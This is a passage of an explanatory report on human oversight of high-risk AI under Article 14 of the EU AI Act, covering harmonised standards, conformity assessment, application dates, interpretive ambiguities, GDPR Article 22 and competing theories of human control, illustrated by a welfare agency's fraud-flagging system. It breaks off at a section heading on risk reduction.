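# Human oversight of AI in EU law and standards, and whether human-centric design requires human control

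## Why does EU law on AI depend on technical standards?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means the arrangements by which people monitor an AI system, judge its outputs and can act on them. People disagree about what those arrangements must include. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689 (European Union, 2024), requires that people can effectively oversee every AI system that the Act classes as high-risk. The Act does not specify details such as what an overseer must see on the screen or how quickly she must be able to stop the system. It leaves them to technical standards, which private bodies write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive.

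### The Act and its high-risk class

The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service last updated in October 2026, describes a law that regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, by their capabilities. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and mostly requires disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes. High-risk systems fall between these two groups. Companies may sell them and public bodies may use them if the systems meet the requirements of Articles 8 to 15, which include risk management, data quality, record keeping, human oversight and accuracy.

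According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first covers systems that are products under the EU legislation in Annex I, such as lifts or medical devices, or safety components of those products, if the product needs an assessment by an outside body. The second is through Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas, which the law firm Addleshaw Goddard gives as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice.

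A system that falls under one of the uses listed in Annex III is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that judgement and register the system. CMS's *EU Commission opens public discussion on draft guidelines* notes that this exemption does not apply to systems that profile people.

### Providers, deployers and a welfare agency

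Most duties under the Act fall on providers and deployers. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is a person or body that uses the system under its authority. A deployer need not understand or control the technology. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) reports that, under the Commission's guidelines on the Act's transparency rules, a deployer takes responsibility for the decision to use the system and for how it is used, which "does not necessarily require technical control".

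**Example: a welfare agency selects claims for investigation**

A welfare agency receives more benefit claims than its staff can check in depth, so it buys an AI system from a software company. The system compares each claim with other records and flags claims that show signs of error or fraud. A case handler opens each flagged claim and decides whether to investigate it. The agency may withhold payment in the meantime.

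The software company is the provider and the agency is the deployer. The case handler is the overseer if the agency assigns her that task. If the agency had built the system itself and put it into service under its own name, it would be both provider and deployer.

Point 5(a) of Annex III classes as high-risk the AI systems that public authorities use to "evaluate the eligibility of natural persons for essential public assistance benefits and services", and to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples from the European Commission, applies this point to almost exactly this case. The Commission reasons that the flag determines whether an application faces further scrutiny, delay, suspension or possible refusal, so the system materially influences access to the benefit. The Commission therefore rejects an objection the software company might raise,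 that its system evaluates nobody's eligibility and only chooses which files a person reads first.

In its other examples, a system that only works out which office should handle an application is outside point 5(a) because it does not assess the applicant. A tool that translates applications is within point 5(a), but the filter exempts it because the translation does not determine anything about eligibility.

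The case handler does not affect the classification. Addleshaw Goddard explain that human involvement cannot change the purpose for which a provider intends a system, so it cannot take the system out of the high-risk class. Once a system is classified as high-risk, human involvement is one of the requirements it has to meet. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and in November 2026 Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described them as a draft.

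### How a legal requirement becomes a standard

The EU has regulated products in this way since the mid-1980s. Ho-Dac (2023), in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, recounts that the Community's attempts to harmonise national product rules had by then become too extensive. From 1985 the legislator confined itself to "essential requirements" of safety, health and other public interests, and left the technical specifications to standards bodies. A reform in 2008 strengthened the checks on products before and after they reach the market. The AI Act follows the same model. A standard that the bodies write at the Commission's request to support an EU law is a harmonised standard, and it passes through these stages:

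1. **Request.** The Commission asks the European standards bodies for standards and specifies which legal requirements they should cover. For the AI Act it turned to CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for standardisation and for electrotechnical standardisation. The European Commission lists ten areas in its answers to common questions on the subject, and human oversight is one of them.
2. **Drafting.** CEN and CENELEC set up a joint technical committee, JTC 21, in 2021. Its experts come from industry, academia and civil society, and they apply through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings as counsellors and observers but do not draft.
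3. **Public enquiry.** The national standards bodies invite comments on the draft and vote on it. A second, formal vote normally follows. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided that AI standards could go straight to publication after a positive enquiry vote, according to the Longterm Wiki, a secondary source that summarises their announcement.
4. **Publication.** CEN and CENELEC publish the text as a European standard, with the prefix EN. (Drafts carry the prefix prEN.) Anyone may now use it, but it does not yet have any special effect under the Act.
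5. **Assessment.** The Commission reviews the substance of the standard against the requirements of the Act.
6. **Citation.** If the Commission finds that the standard reflects the law accurately, it publishes a reference to it in the *Official Journal of the European Union*. An annex to the standard shows which clause answers to which legal requirement.
7. **Presumption of conformity.** From then on the authorities must presume that a system which complies with the standard also complies with the legal requirements that the standard covers.

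One AI standard, EN 18286, has completed the harmonisation process. It describes a quality management system, meaning the procedures by which a provider organises its own compliance. Its public enquiry began on 30 October 2025, according to the Longterm Wiki. Digital Policy Alert (2026) records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission had cited it. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as part of a wider suite. That suite includes the standard on human oversight, which is still a draft.

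The European Commission prefers to rely on existing international standards where it can, and using one would have saved time. ISO/IEC 42001, which helps organisations set up an AI management system, was a candidate for quality management. But the Commission judged that the standard's goals and definitions did not match those of the Act, and asked for a new standard.

The last stage matters most to a provider. In the European Commission's account, the presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to the public authorities, who have to show that a system does not conform. But under Article 40, which the Commission restates in its formal request to the standards bodies, the presumption extends only to the requirements covered by the cited standard, or by the part of it that the provider has applied. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity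 with Article 17, on quality management, so a provider who follows it fully still has to prove by other means that people can oversee the system.

Some critics object to giving private texts this much legal weight. Ho-Dac, a professor of private law and volunteer expert on the French standardisation commission for AI, set out their case while the Act was still a draft. Harmonised standards are adopted without democratic debate, and the *Official Journal* does not print their full text, yet the EU's Court of Justice has held that they form part of EU law. However, Member States and the European Parliament can object to a standard that falls short of the law, and the Court can rule on it.

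The AI Act poses a difficulty that earlier product laws did not, because it protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety. Standards committees are used to recording the technical state of the art, but they have far less practice in deciding, for example, what a benefit claimant's rights require of a case handler. Ho-Dac nevertheless concludes that the standards should take fundamental rights into account and that experts in this field of law should help write them. Industry has not been the only participant. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, though this does not show how much influence it had.

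### What a provider must show without a standard

Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a provider that does not apply them, or for which none exist yet, must show in some other way that its system meets the Act's requirements. Article 17 requires the provider's quality management system to set out how the provider will ensure compliance where it does not apply harmonised standards in full. Annex IV then requires the technical documentation to describe in detail the solutions the provider adopted.

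Without a cited standard, the software company in the example would have to decide for itself what "effectively oversee" requires of a fraud-flagging system, write down its reasons, and defend them if an authority disagreed. A cited standard would let it point to the clauses it had followed. Most providers will therefore prefer to use the standard, even though no law obliges them to.

If no suitable harmonised standard exists, Article 41 allows the Commission to adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications, by implementing act. It may do so only if it has already requested a standard and the standards bodies refused, missed the deadline, or produced a text that does not comply with the request or does not sufficiently address fundamental rights concerns. In addition, the *Official Journal* must contain no reference to a suitable standard, and none may be expected within a reasonable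 period. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, but they are less voluntary because a provider who departs from them has to justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

### Who checks conformity

Conformity assessment means verifying, before a system goes on the market or into service, that it meets the requirements for high-risk systems. For most of the uses in Annex III, the provider does this itself, without a public authority or independent laboratory, under a procedure called internal control. The provider verifies its quality management system, examines its technical documentation, and signs a declaration of conformity.

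The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirm that outside assessors, which EU law calls notified bodies, are involved in Annex III only for biometric systems. Even for those systems, a provider that has applied harmonised standards in full may choose internal control instead. Products under Annex I follow the procedure of their own sector. If that procedure allows a manufacturer to skip outside assessment, the manufacturer may now do so only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In these cases, applying standards makes compliance easier to prove and also allows a company to release a system without outside assessment.

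No such condition protects the benefit claimants in the example. The software company may assess its own system whether or not it has followed a standard. Outside scrutiny comes later, from the national market surveillance authority, which can examine systems already in use. Legal 500 reports that Germany has given the central supervisory role to its Federal Network Agency. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority where their work requires it. If the company has followed a cited standard on oversight, these authorities start by presuming that its arrangements are good enough, so they would find it hard to make up for a weak standard afterwards.

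### When the duties apply

The duties for high-risk systems are not yet in application. Those for Annex III systems were due on 2 August 2026. A few days before that date an amending law entered into force, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is the common name of Regulation 2026/1744. It sets these dates:

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
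| Products and safety components under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Late standards were a main reason for the delay. In the recitals, the European Union cites delays to standards, common specifications and guidance, as well as the slow appointment of national authorities, and concludes that the original date would have raised costs without justification. However, the new dates do not depend on the standards. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that the legislator chose fixed dates and advises companies not to plan on a further extension. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) gave the same dates on 3 December 2026.

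A standard on oversight may not be ready in time. EN 18286 took just under a year to go from the start of its enquiry to legal effect. A draft that began its enquiry in mid-December 2026 and moved at the same pace would take legal effect at about the time the duties for Annex III systems begin, leaving providers no time to apply it.

Public bodies may have longer to comply. The Act generally applies to a high-risk system that was in use before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. If the welfare agency puts its system into service in November 2027 and the design stays the same, the Act's oversight requirement might not apply to it until August 2030. The recitals extend this grace period to every unit of the same type and model,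 so the software company could keep selling the unchanged system to other agencies after December 2027.

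## What does Article 14 require, and where is its wording open?

Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, the provider of every such system will have to comply with the five paragraphs of Article 14. Their wording has not changed since the Council of the EU published it in 2024. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended many neighbouring articles but not this one. However, it allows the Commission to limit certain requirements, including human oversight, for products under Annex I where the product's own legislation protects people at least as well. The welfare agency's system is not such a product, so Article 14 will apply to it in full.

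### The five paragraphs

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design and develop the system, with suitable interface tools, so that natural persons can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Testing before release is therefore not enough. A second AI system that monitors the first may help, but it cannot replace the natural persons.

Paragraph 2 requires oversight to aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular risks that persist after the provider has met the other requirements. These include risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, such as a welfare agency treating a flag as proof of fraud. Risk reduction is the only purpose Article 14 names, but *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) collects other reasons for wanting oversight. These include improved accuracy and the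 hope, taken from the legal scholar Lena Enqvist, that people are better than AI systems at bringing ethical considerations and social norms into a decision.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, "when technically feasible", identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For instance, the software company could program the screen to show which records conflict with a claim. It could also instruct the agency to have a second case handler read the file before anyone withholds payment. The company must identify either measure before it supplies the system.

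Paragraph 4 lists what the overseer must be in a position to do. The provider must supply the system in such a way that she is enabled, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that she can detect and deal with anomalies. The case handler should know, for example, if the system often mismatches claimants who have two surnames.
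- (b) to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output of an automated system.
- (c) to interpret the output correctly. A flag may mean only that two records disagree.
- (d) to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
- (e) to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state.

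The last item fits machines better than office software. A robot arm is usually safe when it stands still. If the agency stops its fraud-flagging system, payments the system has suspended may stay suspended, and Article 14 does not specify whether that counts as a safe state.

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces). The deployer may not act or decide on the basis of an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A wrong match in these areas can deprive someone of their liberty, so the exception removes much of the rule's protection if national legislators use it freely.

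### Linked duties in Articles 13, 26 and 27

Article 14 addresses the provider. Several other articles determine whether the provider's arrangements reach the person at the screen.

Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions for use that describe the oversight measures, the level of accuracy the deployer can expect, and known circumstances that may create risks. Where appropriate, the instructions must also state how well the system performs for specific groups of people. The case handler needs this performance information to notice, for example, that the system wrongly flags migrants' claims more often than other people's.

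Before first use, the agency must itself carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27, because it is a body governed by public law. The assessment describes, among other things, how the agency will implement the oversight measures and what it will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints. The agency notifies the market surveillance authority of the results. The Digital Omnibus lets the agency reuse or refer to parts of its data protection impact assessment.

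Under Article 26, the agency must follow the instructions when it uses the system, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authority without undue delay. It must also keep any system logs it controls for at least six months and tell claimants that it uses the system on them. Beyond this, it is free to organise its own staff and resources. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary published by In Principle, notes that the Act clearly calls for oversight but is less clear about the particular duties of those who use the systems.

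The Omnibus weakened a related duty in Article 4. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate in AI. They now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. Article 26 still requires overseers to have the necessary competence, so the agency could not justify using an untrained case handler as an overseer by pointing to a general course it had offered to all staff.

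Recital 73 explains the reasons for Article 14. Recitals are the numbered reasons that precede the articles of an EU law. They are not binding by themselves, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page from an independent information service, notes. Recital 73 goes further than the Article in some respects. It calls for built-in operational constraints that the system itself cannot override, and for mechanisms that inform the overseer "if, when and how to intervene". It also says that the provider's measures should, where appropriate, guarantee the overseer's competence, training and authority, which Article 26 makes the deployer's responsibility. The recital is more lenient on the two-person rule. The two people may come from the same organisation, one of them may be the operator, and automatically recording their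 separate verifications in the system's logs could be sufficient.

### Official guidance on Article 14

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk and do not interpret Article 14. They announce further guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, which include Article 14, and on the obligations of providers and deployers. Duball, in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, reports that the draft came out on 19 May 2026, after the Commission had missed a February deadline.

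Some national authorities have already issued guidance on Article 14. The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's supervisory agency for AI, goes through the article paragraph by paragraph and uses a system that grants social aid as one of its two examples. It is not binding, and AESIA intends to revise it as the European standards and Commission guidelines develop, but it is a useful sign of what an authority may expect. For instance, to keep overseers aware of automation bias, AESIA recommends training and a "forced error mode", in which the system deliberately produces wrong output to test whether its users notice.

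A provider therefore has only the wording of Article 14 to determine how far its duties go, and at least five expressions in it can reasonably be read in more than one way.

### "Effectively"

Sterz and colleagues found that earlier research had not sufficiently addressed when human oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) still describes defining clear standards for effective oversight as a challenge.

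On a narrow interpretation, the word describes the overseer's means. The system meets the requirement if a competent person who does her job properly has what she needs to notice a problem and act on it. Paragraph 1 supports this interpretation because it requires only that people *can* oversee the system. The software company would have to show that the case handler's screen displays the conflicting records and lets her drop a flag. The agency would have to show that it trained her and gave her the authority to drop flags.

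Under the wider interpretation, compliance depends on results. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that Article 14 makes effectiveness the legal standard, and that the requirement becomes meaningless if nobody checks whether the measures achieved their goal. The paper makes this argument about the clause on automation bias, but it applies equally to the rest of the Article. On this view the agency needs figures, which it could get by asking a second team to examine a sample of flagged claims afresh and then counting how many of the wrong flags the case handler had caught. If she had caught almost none, the oversight would have failed, however good her screen was.

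Neither interpretation fits the text completely. Under paragraph 2, oversight shall *aim* to reduce risk, which is less than a promise of success. But if results never matter, "effectively" adds very little to "overseen". A court might well require the provider to have some evidence that oversight works under conditions like the agency's, without requiring it to guarantee success.

Sterz and colleagues also fall between the two. They derive effectiveness from the aim of reducing risk, but their conditions describe the overseer, who must have the power to change the outcome, sufficient knowledge, control over her own actions, and the right intentions. A case handler whose manager reinstates every flag she drops would lack that power, and her choices would be what they call "pseudo-options".

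### "Commensurate" and "as appropriate and proportionate"

Paragraph 3 ties the amount of oversight to risk, autonomy and context, but has no rule for cases where one factor supports more oversight and another supports less. The welfare agency's system is such a case. It has little autonomy, because it flags claims and a case handler decides what to do, but the risk is high, because a family may lose its income while the agency investigates.

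The software company could argue that low autonomy justifies light measures, and that a short manual and a yearly review of the figures would be enough because a person already looks at every flag. A claimants' organisation could answer that the measures should follow the gravity of the harm. It would want a case handler to examine the whole file before the agency withholds any payment, and perhaps a second person to confirm the suspension. The claimants' argument seems stronger. Paragraph 4(b) treats automation bias as a particular concern in systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, so the Act does not treat the presence of a human decision-maker as a reason for lighter measures.

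AESIA adds, however, that other things being equal, the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more demanding its verification and governance must be. On this view, an agency that receives more flags than its staff can study individually would have to compensate, for example by regularly auditing the system's errors.

The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate", which precedes the five abilities in paragraph 4, is ambiguous. It could qualify how the provider secures each ability, in which case the overseer must always have all five and only their form and extent vary. It could also qualify the list itself, in which case the provider may leave out an ability that makes no sense for its system.

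Suppose the company's software produces a list of flagged claims every night. The company might say that a stop button would be pointless because the agency can ignore the list. If all five abilities are compulsory, the agency still needs a procedure for halting the nightly run and someone with the authority to use it. AESIA appears to take this stricter view. It treats item (e) as a requirement to have a mechanism or procedure for deactivating the system, and regards items (d) and (e) as determining the level of human oversight. The wording of item (e) gives this view some support, since it accepts "a similar procedure" in place of a button, so a provider with an unusual system could comply without dropping the item.

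It is also unclear whether the measures should be proportionate to risk alone or also to cost, which Article 14 does not mention. If only risk counts, the agency cannot refuse its case handlers more time per file on the ground that it would have to hire staff, whereas it can at least raise that point if cost also counts.

### "Enabled"

Under paragraph 4, the provider must supply the system so that overseers "are enabled" to do the five things listed there. In everyday language, "enabled" can mean given either the opportunity or the skill, so a person can enable someone to swim by opening a pool to her or by teaching her.

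Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will take the easier interpretation and treat their duty to enable awareness of automation bias as a duty merely to notify users of it. The software company would put a page about automation bias in the manual and a warning on the login screen, and the agency would circulate the manual. On the more demanding interpretation, the case handler must be able to oversee the system under her actual working conditions. If the agency gives her eighty flagged claims a day, she has about six minutes for each in an eight-hour shift, so even a well-designed override button would not help her much.

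The demanding interpretation is hard to apply because the provider does not set the case handler's workload. The provider can design the interface and write the instructions, but the agency decides staffing, so Article 26 has to cover that part. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that Article 14 should guide what competence, training and support the deployer must provide. If that is right, "necessary support" includes enough time, and the agency would have to limit the number of flags per case handler or ask the provider to raise the threshold at which the system flags a claim. The provider should state in the instructions how long a proper check takes. Otherwise the agency cannot plan its staffing, and each side can later blame the other.

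### "When technically feasible"

This condition applies only to measures that the provider builds into the system. It may mean that the provider must build in every measure it can and leave to the deployer only what software cannot do. The condition would have little purpose if providers could ignore feasible measures. However, paragraph 3 lets the provider ensure oversight through "either one or both" types of measure. Taken literally, this allows the provider to choose instructions over software even where the software would be easy to write.

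The choice determines whether the company or the agency does the work. The company could program the system to withhold its fraud score until the case handler has recorded her own view of the claim. If built-in measures take priority where feasible, the company must do this whenever the risks call for such a safeguard. If it may choose, it can instead write in the manual that case handlers should form their own view before looking at the score. The agency would then have to train them to do this, check that they do, and accept that they won't do it on busy days.

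Whether a measure counts as feasible also depends on whether the test applies to the choice of model or to the finished product. A company that has chosen a complex statistical model may be unable to display the reasons for a particular flag, though it might have been able to with a simpler model. Article 14(1) covers design as well as development, so an authority would have good grounds to ask whether the measure was feasible when the company chose the model.

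### What Article 14 leaves out

Article 14 does not state how often overseers must succeed. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy for the AI system itself, and the provider must declare that level and the metrics in the instructions. No provision requires such a figure for the system and its overseer together. The software company must therefore tell the agency how often its flags are wrong, but nobody has to tell the claimants how many wrong flags the case handler misses. That number would be hard to produce because, as Laux and Ruschemeier point out, the provider, the deployer and the courts may disagree about the correct outcome on questions of fairness.

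Article 14 also does not require a person to take each decision. Item (d) gives the overseer the power to set aside the output in any particular situation, not a duty to approve every output. Where the legislator wanted to make action conditional on human confirmation, it did so explicitly, as in the two-person rule. Article 26(10) likewise forbids law enforcement authorities to take decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on the output of systems that identify people remotely after the event. No similar rule exists for welfare benefits. Under Article 14 alone, the agency could let the system suspend payments automatically and have case handlers review the suspensions afterwards, if this oversight were effective and commensurate with the risks.

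The guide from AESIA, the Spanish authority, moves between the two positions. It says that human intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases neither possible nor desirable, and asks only for human presence at some point in the process. Its example is an automatic system for granting aid. The officials responsible receive information about the system's accuracy, whether it complies with the aid policy and whether it treats similar families alike. But in explaining automation bias, the same guide says that the people who interact with the system must make the final decision, which, applied strictly, would require changing the aid example.

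Finally, the Article does not specify who is responsible when oversight fails. Suppose a claimant goes without benefits for two months because the system relied on an old address and the case handler did not notice. The company can reply that its screen showed the record's date, the agency can reply that it trained the case handler, and she can reply that she had six minutes. The Act gives the company and the agency separate duties and exposes the company to substantial fines if it breaches Article 14. It does not specify how to divide responsibility between them when each has done part of its job, and it imposes no oversight duty on the case handler personally.

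The division can also shift without anyone intending it. A deployer takes over the provider's obligations if it makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system or, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) notes, puts its own name or trademark on the system. An agency that replaces the company's logo with its own so that staff see a familiar screen may then have to ensure compliance with Article 14 itself.

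### The right in Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

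| | AI Act, Article 14 | GDPR, Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | A requirement that the provider's system must meet | A right of the person affected |
| When it applies | Whenever the system is high-risk, even if a person decides | Only if the decision is solely automated and its effects are significant |
| What the human does | Oversees the system and can step in | Takes the decision, or reviews it under an exception |

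A deployer can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR, but not the AI Act, by having a person take the decision. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system stays high-risk whether or not a person is involved.

In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice considered how much a person must contribute before a decision stops being "solely" automated. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores. A woman who had been refused a loan asked it for information about her data, and it disclosed her score but withheld the details of the calculation. It argued that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. The Court disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the third party that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with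 the person. The Court reasoned that people would otherwise lose protection whenever one company calculated the score and another made the decision.

A claimant could use this reasoning against the welfare agency. If case handlers suspend payment after nearly every flag, she can argue that they draw strongly on the flag and that it is therefore the real decision. Her argument has to overcome the differences from SCHUFA, which concerned contracts and a score that one company passed to another, while the agency runs the system itself under public law. Opening an investigation may also not affect her significantly enough, though losing her monthly payment probably does. If she succeeds, the agency needs a national law that authorises the automated decision and contains suitable safeguards.

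The judgment interprets a different law, but it is relevant to Article 14 because the Court looked at how much weight people gave the output in practice. An authority assessing whether oversight is effective could do the same by comparing how often case handlers depart from the flags with how often the flags are wrong.

The Digital Omnibus on AI amends the AI Act and two product laws but leaves Article 22 of the GDPR unchanged. It confirms that the AI Act does not affect the GDPR, apart from special rules on using personal data to detect bias and in regulatory sandboxes. A separate Commission proposal of November 2025 would reword Article 22. The new text would state the conditions under which organisations may take solely automated decisions, instead of a right not to be subject to them. It would also clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could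 have taken it. The exception that matters to a welfare agency, for decisions that national law authorises, would remain.

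## What are the competing readings of human oversight?

People who argue about Article 14 often use "oversight" to mean different things. Some mean that a person makes each decision, and others that a person watches the system and can step in. Still others mean any human involvement that reduces harm, or a claimant's chance to have a person reconsider her case. An arrangement at the welfare agency can count as oversight in one of these senses but not in another.

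### In the loop, on the loop and in command

The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the Commission, published its ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI in 2019. The European Commission puts "human agency and oversight" first in its list of the seven requirements in those guidelines and names three approaches to oversight. The guidelines define them by what people are able to do:

- Human in the loop: people can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. At the agency, a case handler opens each flagged claim before anything happens to it.
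- Human on the loop: people can intervene during the design cycle and monitor the system in operation. Agency staff help to set the rules for flagging, then follow the figures while the system works through the claims.
- Human in command: people can oversee the system's overall activity, including its wider social and legal effects, and decide when and how to use it. The agency's director might decide to keep it away from disability benefits altogether.

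Later writers use "on the loop" more narrowly. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes a usage in which people on the loop are supervisors who intervene only when necessary, and the term no longer covers involvement in the design cycle. An agency contracting for a "human on the loop" system should therefore check whether it will have a say in the company's flagging threshold or will only get a dashboard.

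These labels describe people's position relative to the system, and an agency can use all three approaches at once. The labels do not specify what those people must know, how much power they need or what they should achieve, and the four readings below differ on these points.

### Control over each decision

On this reading, a system is under human oversight only if a person takes or expressly authorises each decision that affects someone. The system may compare records and recommend an investigation, but nothing happens to the claim until the case handler decides.

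The strictest reading of human oversight comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has launched them. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) reports that Peter Asaro and others insist that a human operator must take a "near-time decision" to start each individual attack. ISO/IEC TR 24368, an international technical report on ethical and societal concerns about AI, contains a civilian version. It requires high-risk systems to have a qualified human in the loop who authorises automated decisions, according to *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023). The Spanish authority AESIA likewise says that the people who interact with a system must make the final decision.

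The reading is attractive for claimants because somebody answers for each decision and can catch a mistake before it does harm. But the case handler controls only what happens to flagged claims, since the software company's threshold determined which claims she would see. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make the general point that a person in the loop may influence one part of a process but not other parts that matter more morally.

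### Control without deciding each case

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory requires human control but does not require a person to decide each case. The phrase "meaningful human control" had spread among campaigners and governments in the weapons debate, but policy-makers and designers had no detailed account of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven drew one from the philosophy of moral responsibility. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that a person is responsible for an action if the mechanism that led to it responds to reasons and is her own, which excludes, for instance, actions under the influence of a phobia or brainwashing. The theory of meaningful human control extends this idea from a single mind to a mechanism made up of people and machines, and sets two necessary conditions.

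The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Good results so far are not enough, because the system must also behave correctly if circumstances change. One example is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error until someone noticed that it was detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. For the welfare agency, tracking means roughly that:

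1. if a claim showed real signs of fraud, the system would flag it;
2. if the claim did not, the system would not flag it, even if the claimant had two surnames or had recently moved;
3. if the agency decided that a late form no longer justified an investigation, the system would stop flagging late forms.

A system that works with probabilities can meet the condition, provided that someone sets a reasonable threshold for how reliable it has to be.

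The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, its capabilities and possible effects on the world, and also that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. The same person must meet both requirements. Suppose the company's programmers know that the software handles old addresses badly but assume that the agency will deal with it, while the agency's managers accept responsibility for suspensions but believe the software is nearly perfect. Then nobody meets both requirements, so nobody controls the system in the relevant sense.

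A person can satisfy these conditions from a distance. The weapons scholar Roorda argued that a commander keeps control if he follows proper targeting procedures before deployment, even if no operator is involved in the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that the person in control need not be close in time or space, but doubt that existing procedures are enough, since commanders may not understand such complex systems. People can also gain control by simplifying the system's surroundings, for example with separate lanes for self-driving cars. The agency could do the same by using its software only on claims with reliable records.

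The theory has two limits that matter for a welfare agency. First, a system under full meaningful human control can still serve a bad purpose, such as discouraging claimants with needless investigations. Second, the tracking condition refers to "relevant" reasons but does not specify whose reasons count. A ministry that wants savings and a claimant who needs her rent money would consider different reasons relevant.

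### Monitoring with the power to intervene

On a more modest reading, oversight means that a person watches the system at work and can change its outputs or stop it, whether or not she makes the decisions herself. Sterz and colleagues use a similar working definition, in which at least one natural person supervises the system, typically with the authority to influence its operations or effects. In 2017 guidance quoted by Laux, the EU's former working party of data protection authorities added that oversight must be more than "a token gesture" and that the person needs the "authority and competence to change the decision".

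At the agency, the system could then suspend payments by itself. A small team would monitor the suspension rates for each type of benefit, reverse suspensions that look wrong and halt the system if the rates jump. This needs far fewer staff than having a person decide every claim, but a family may lose its income before anyone has looked at its file.

Laux's distinction between constitutive and corrective oversight separates this arrangement from the previous reading. Oversight is constitutive if no decision exists until a person makes it, and corrective if a person can only step in after the decision has been made. His test is whether the person's involvement could have changed the initial output. A doctor who decides on treatment after reading an AI diagnosis exercises constitutive oversight, while auditors and appeal bodies exercise corrective oversight. One organisation can have both.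 Meta's content moderators decide whether some posts stay online, and its Oversight Board can reverse the company's decisions afterwards.

At the welfare agency, one software setting can determine whether the case handler's role is constitutive or corrective. Her role is constitutive if payment continues until she acts on a flag. It is corrective if the system stops payment as soon as it flags a claim and she can only restore it afterwards. If she is ill for a week, flagged claimants are still paid under the first setting but not under the second.

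The software company also influences the initial output when it sets the fraud threshold, so Laux would decide case by case whether developers count as overseers. He would give them some oversight duties where the user's oversight would otherwise be largely ineffective. He says the difference between constituting and correcting a decision may affect who is liable for damage, and he uses it to decide which institutional safeguards suit each kind of overseer.

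### Risk reduction judged by results

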